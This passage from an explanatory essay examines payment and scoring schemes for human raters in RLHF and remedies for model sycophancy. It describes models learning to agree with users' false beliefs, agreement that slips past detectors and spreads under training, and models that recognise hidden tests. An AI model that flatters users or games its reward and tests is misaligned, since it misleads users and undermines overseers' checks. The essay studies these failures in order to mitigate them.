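The usual alternative is to have an expert judge the same pairs, but this works badly when careful people disagree. On pairs like the one about sound, where 70% of careful raters pick the accurate answer, a fully attentive rater matches an equally careful expert 58% of the time. If her attention drops to 80%, she matches the expert 56.4% of the time. Distinguishing these two rates would take several thousand expert checks, whereas distinguishing 95% from 86% would take fewer than 100 repeated pairs.

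Expert checks work better on real data than in this example, but still not well enough. Liu and colleagues estimate that on three of four datasets, even the best possible test would need 100 to 500 checks per rater. They point out that a company that could afford that many checks every week could hire the experts to do the rating instead.

The weakness of using consistency to measure attention is that it assumes careless raters choose at random. A rater who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent, so she looks more attentive than the most careful rater. Paying for consistency encourages rules like this and penalises raters who change their minds after learning something.

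If a vendor shows raters the same pair of answers twice, swapping the answers' positions the second time would catch only raters who choose by position. The vendor could instead make a change that doesn't affect accuracy, such as padding the shorter answer or making the blunt one friendlier. A rater who judges by accuracy should keep her choice, while one who judges by length or warmth may switch.

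### Paying for agreement that habit can't explain

Raters who are paid to match each other can earn money by agreeing without reading. Multi-task peer prediction tries to fix this by subtracting the agreement that habit alone would produce. In the version Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed in 2013, a rater gains a point if she and a peer give the same answer on a shared comparison. She loses a point if her answer on a second comparison matches the peer's answer on a third. The second and third comparisons are unrelated, so a match between those answers isn't evidence of quality.

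Suppose raters answer "left" or "right", the software shuffles the positions, and both raters behave alike on pairs like the one about sound.

| What both raters do | Match on the same comparison | Match on different comparisons | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read carefully | 58% | 50% | 0.08 |
| Flip coins | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always click left | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Always pick the longer answer | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

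A rater now earns more by reading carefully than by always clicking left. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) explains that with two possible answers, the honest equilibrium pays strictly more than any other. The paper extends the method to more than two answers, but guarantees only that no equilibrium pays more than honesty and that honesty pays strictly more than answering without looking.

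The last row of the table doesn't fit this guarantee because the theory assumes that a rater can report only her considered judgment, when she can also go by length, which takes almost no effort to observe. If length is unrelated to quality, a lone rater who goes by it among careful colleagues earns zero on average, so honesty is still an equilibrium. But raters who all go by length earn about six times as much as raters who all read, and kappa also doesn't distinguish agreement based on length from agreement based on quality.

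The theory also assumes that raters approach every comparison the same way and can't tell which ones will earn or lose points. *The Square Root Agreement Rule for Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Online Platforms* (2015) notes that certain extensions require both raters in each pair to do many tasks, because they have to estimate how the two raters' answers are related.

The guarantee concerns average scores, so a threshold bonus could undo it. Suppose a vendor pays a bonus to anyone who doesn't score below zero on one round of three comparisons. Two careful raters would miss the bonus 21% of the time, while two who always click left would never miss it. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) look for rules that make honesty best for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one, whatever their attitude to risk. They find that no existing rule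 does this without strong assumptions.

One fix is to turn the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize, so that only a rater's average score matters. In the example, careful raters would win 54% of the time and raters who flip a coin would win 50%, so most of the outcome would depend on luck. For two-way choices, Zhang and colleagues propose a rule called enforced agreement, which reflects effort better than other rules with the same guarantee.

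None of this helps a rater who knows she is in a minority, such as the nurse who spots a wrong dose. Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, is designed to help. Each rater gives an answer and also predicts how many others will choose each option. Answers that are more common than predicted score higher. If 20% of raters say the dose is wrong when the typical prediction was 10%, that answer scores ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.69, while the majority's answer scores ln(0.8/0.9), or −0.12. The method requires raters to start from similar background beliefs. It also requires many people to judge the same comparison, so a vendor that has two or three people judge each pair can't use it.

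A company with some access to trustworthy answers may do better with a much simpler scheme that usually pays raters whatever they answer and occasionally rewards them for matching a trusted evaluator. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove that this scheme gives stronger incentives than a large set of peer-prediction rules and needs less access to trusted answers.

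Suppose reading properly takes effort worth 50 cents and raises a rater's chance of matching the expert from 50% to 90%. If the company checks one comparison in ten, a bonus of $12.50 for each match just covers the effort (0.1 × 0.4 × $12.50 = $0.50). The result allows for mistakes by the trusted evaluators but assumes they aren't biased, and a reviewer who likes flattery is biased.

### Raters who look carefully and then misreport

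Some raters skim but honestly report what they saw, while others read closely but report what they think the reviewer wants. A scheme that fixes one problem can worsen the other. For example, a bonus for matching the reviewer can get a rater to read closely but also reward her for reporting the reviewer's likely opinion instead of her own.

Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan put both problems into one model in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. A rater chooses how much effort to make and whether to report truthfully, and the model's other assumptions mirror those of reward modelling for RLHF. They define three properties of a good payment scheme. Roughly, reporting without looking shouldn't be an equilibrium, honest reporting should be one, and the scheme should reward effort. They proposed a scheme called Acyclic Peer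 Agreement, but at that point they only hoped to prove that it had all three properties.

Other raters may care about the model itself. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) studies raters who want to pull the training data towards their own preferences. Each rater reports a probability that one answer is better, and the developer averages the reports. Suppose one rater believes the probability is 0.6 and two others each report 0.3. An honest report from her gives an average of 0.40, but reporting 1 raises it to 0.53, much closer to her view.

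Taking the median doesn't solve the problem in their model. Each rater wants to give the median report, so they all settle on the same number, which need not match anyone's opinion.

Hao and Duan's remedy is to change how much each rater counts. After each round, the developer finds out which answer was really preferred, recorded as 1 or 0, and multiplies the rater's weight by:

1 − α × (average squared error of her reports)

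Here α sets how much weight a rater loses for a given error. A rater who believes 0.6 expects a squared error of 0.24 if she reports 0.6 and 0.40 if she reports 1. With α = 0.1, 50 rounds of exaggeration would leave her with less than half the weight she would have kept by being honest. A rater therefore keeps the most influence by reporting honestly, and the rule involves no payments. Over time, the developer's combined judgments become nearly as accurate as those of the best single rater.

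This could limit the damage from someone like the contractor who told Cox about deliberately choosing the worst answers. But the scheme depends on learning the true preference later, and Hao and Duan propose learning it from customers' experience. If customers enjoy flattery, the rule will give the most weight to the raters who best predict what flatters customers. Hao and Duan tested the rule only on simulated raters with randomly generated preferences.

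### Telling raters to mark down flattery

A developer can change raters' instructions without changing their pay. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes an OpenAI project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what the user wants, then rate and critique several replies. The ratings run from one to seven, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*. One aim of the project is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic.

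A rater on this project who wants to please a reviewer should mark flattery down, so conformity ought to push the labels away from sycophancy. The raters didn't write the prompts, so they have no mistakes of their own to defend. They have to write the summary whichever reply they prefer, whereas in Beck and colleagues' experiment only people who marked a figure as wrong had to do extra typing, which discouraged them from marking errors.

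The instructions seem better suited to catching a flattering tone than agreement with a false belief. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* says that raters look for "AI-speak", patronising language, emojis and sycophancy, but don't grade accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes. A rater who doesn't know how fast sound travels in water could easily miss the error in Answer B. Training on such ratings might teach a model to drop the compliments without correcting the error, unless other teams check the facts.

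Raters also have to decide how much warmth is too much, since one guide calls for replies that are "appropriately warm". A rater told Cox that the guidelines keep changing and sometimes contradict each other. When that happens, it may be safest for raters to guess what the reviewer wants. Raters might also overcorrect by marking down a reply for agreeing with a user who is right. OpenAI could check this by giving raters the same factual answer twice, once in reply to a user who believes it and once to a user who doesn't. The leaked material describes the project's aims, but it is unclear how much the ratings have changed ChatGPT.

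OpenAI's contractors aren't supposed to use AI for this work. The rules that Cox obtained extend the ban to reviewers, even for grammar and translation, and tell them to judge the overall pattern of someone's work rather than rely on AI-detection software. The ban makes sense, because a rater who asks a chatbot which reply is less sycophantic passes on the chatbot's preference, and AI judges can favour agreement too. Enforcing it is harder. Finishing very quickly is one sign that raises suspicion, so an honest rater who works fast has a reason to slow down even if that doesn't improve her labels.

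### Correcting the reward and leaving the raters alone

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ, from the reward of any answer that agrees with a user's false belief. In the example with the shared shortcut, the agreeing answer scored 0.20 higher than the accurate one, and training raised its share from 50% to 73%. Setting λ to 0.20 cancels that advantage and keeps the share at 50%.

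When answers of each kind have different scores, the formula is:

λ = (1/w) × ln(average of exp(w × reward) for agreeing answers ÷ the same average for corrections)

Here w is the reward weight, and λ is zero if the formula gives a negative number. The right penalty depends on how hard the developer trains. In the earlier example where one agreeing answer in ten was unusually charming, λ is 0 at w = 0.5, 0.07 at w = 1 and 0.86 at w = 2.

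This penalty produces the policy closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced, among all policies no more sycophantic than the starting model. By that measure of closeness, the model keeps as much as possible of whatever else it learned from raters. But the penalty only stops sycophancy from rising. Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy in three open models was already there before preference training, and in such models the penalty would leave most of it in place.

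Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts. They haven't tested it, but they cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy when software picked the best of several answers.

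The penalty needs a reliable way to detect agreement, such as another language model, a small classifier or a probe that reads the model's internal activity. All of these make mistakes, especially when an answer endorses a belief by framing or omission, and training can make the answers they miss more common. Suppose 50% of answers agree at the start, and the detector misses a tenth of those because they never state the false claim outright. With the penalty of 0.20 and a reward weight of 5, the missed answers grow from 5% of all answers to 13%. At a weight of 10, they reach 28%, and total agreement rises to 62%.

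The developer also has to know which users are mistaken, or the model will be penalised for agreeing with people who are right. Where the developer can tell reliably, it could reward accuracy directly. The penalty is probably most useful where a classifier can detect a common misconception but can't grade a whole answer.

### Which remedies work on both raters and models

| Remedy for raters | Counterpart for models | What gets past it |
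|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | Hidden tests with known answers | Shared mistakes, or a model that recognises the test |
| Repeated pairs with an irrelevant detail changed | The same question with and without the user's opinion | Errors that never waver |
| Peer prediction | None | Shared shortcuts |
| Less weight for inaccurate raters | None | Users who prefer flattery |
| Instructions to mark down flattery | None, except through the labels | Errors that raters don't notice |
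| None | Agreement penalty | Agreement that the detector misses |
| Flat pay | A lower reward weight | Carelessness in raters, slower improvement in models |

Raters and models can both be tested by changing an irrelevant detail and checking whether their answers change, and the test works without knowing why they do. Researchers already test models for sycophancy this way, by adding a user's opinion to a neutral question. A rater who switches to a wrong answer when it is reworded in a friendlier tone shows the same kind of dependence on an irrelevant detail, whether she is tired or trying to please someone.

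Peer prediction relies on people wanting money and considering what others will do, so it can't be applied directly to a model. The agreement penalty changes what the model learns but not the deadlines and reviewers that raters work under, and any other bias in their labels still reaches the model.

Weaker incentives are an option for both, and sometimes a better one than closer measurement. Suppose raters on flat pay attend to half of the pairs and flip coins on the rest, so the accurate answer about sound wins 60% of the time. A bonus for matching the reviewer gets them to read everything. But on a share s of pairs they choose what a flattery-loving reviewer would choose, which is the accurate answer only 20% of the time. The accurate answer now wins:

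0.7 − 0.5s

The bonus improves the labels only if s is below 20%. If s is above 40%, the wrong answer wins more often than the right one, which would never happen with lazy raters on flat pay.

With a reviewer who checks facts, the bonus would help at any value of s. Close measurement is therefore worthwhile where a trusted check is easy to run, as with arithmetic or code that has good tests. Flat pay is better where the available checks reward the wrong thing and raters have some other reason to do the job well, such as pride or a job worth keeping. Project Lily reportedly pays more than $50 an hour, which gives raters a lot to lose. That could make them more careful, but also more anxious to please whoever can remove them.

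Developers face the same choice when deciding how hard to train the model. With labels from the shared shortcut, lowering the reward weight from 5 to 1 would make the model give the accurate answer 45% of the time instead of 27%. With careful raters' labels, the same change would reduce accurate answers from 99% to 70%. Lighter training is a sensible precaution for a developer who doubts the labels and can't replace them, but it gives up most of the benefit of good labels.
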